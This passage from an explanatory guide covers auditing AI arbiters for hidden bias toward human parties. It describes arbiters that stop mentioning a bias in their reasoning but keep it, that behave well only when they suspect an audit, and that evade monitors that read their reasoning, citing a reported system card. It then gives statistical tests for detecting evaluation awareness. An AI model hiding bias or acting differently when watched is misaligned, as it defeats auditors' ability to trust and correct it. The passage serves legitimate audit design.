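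If a developer penalized an arbiter whenever its reasoning mentioned that a party was human, the arbiter might stop mentioning it but still favour humans. Auditors reading the reasoning would then lose their best clue to the bias. Developers should therefore keep the arbiter's written reasoning out of its training targets. Auditors should ask whether developers have done this, and should give more weight to mirror pairs than to the arbiter's explanations.

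### Models that recognise tests

An arbiter could also behave well only when it suspects an audit. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Audits that use invented disputes may therefore become less informative as models improve.

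To measure how recognisable the invented disputes are, the auditor can mix 50 real case files with 50 invented ones and ask a copy of the arbiter which are invented. Coin flips would get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time, so a score that high suggests that the arbiter can tell the two kinds apart. A low score is weaker evidence that it can't, because the copy may not reveal everything it notices. Asking other models too would help.

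The auditor can also resubmit real disputes, unchanged, to fresh copies of the arbiter during the audit. If the arbiter ruled for the human in 70 of 100 real disputes but the copies do so in only 50 of the same disputes, the arbiter is probably treating the audit differently from real cases. To rule out ordinary drift, the auditor should resubmit the files soon after the original rulings and give the copies the same record of earlier decisions that the arbiter had.
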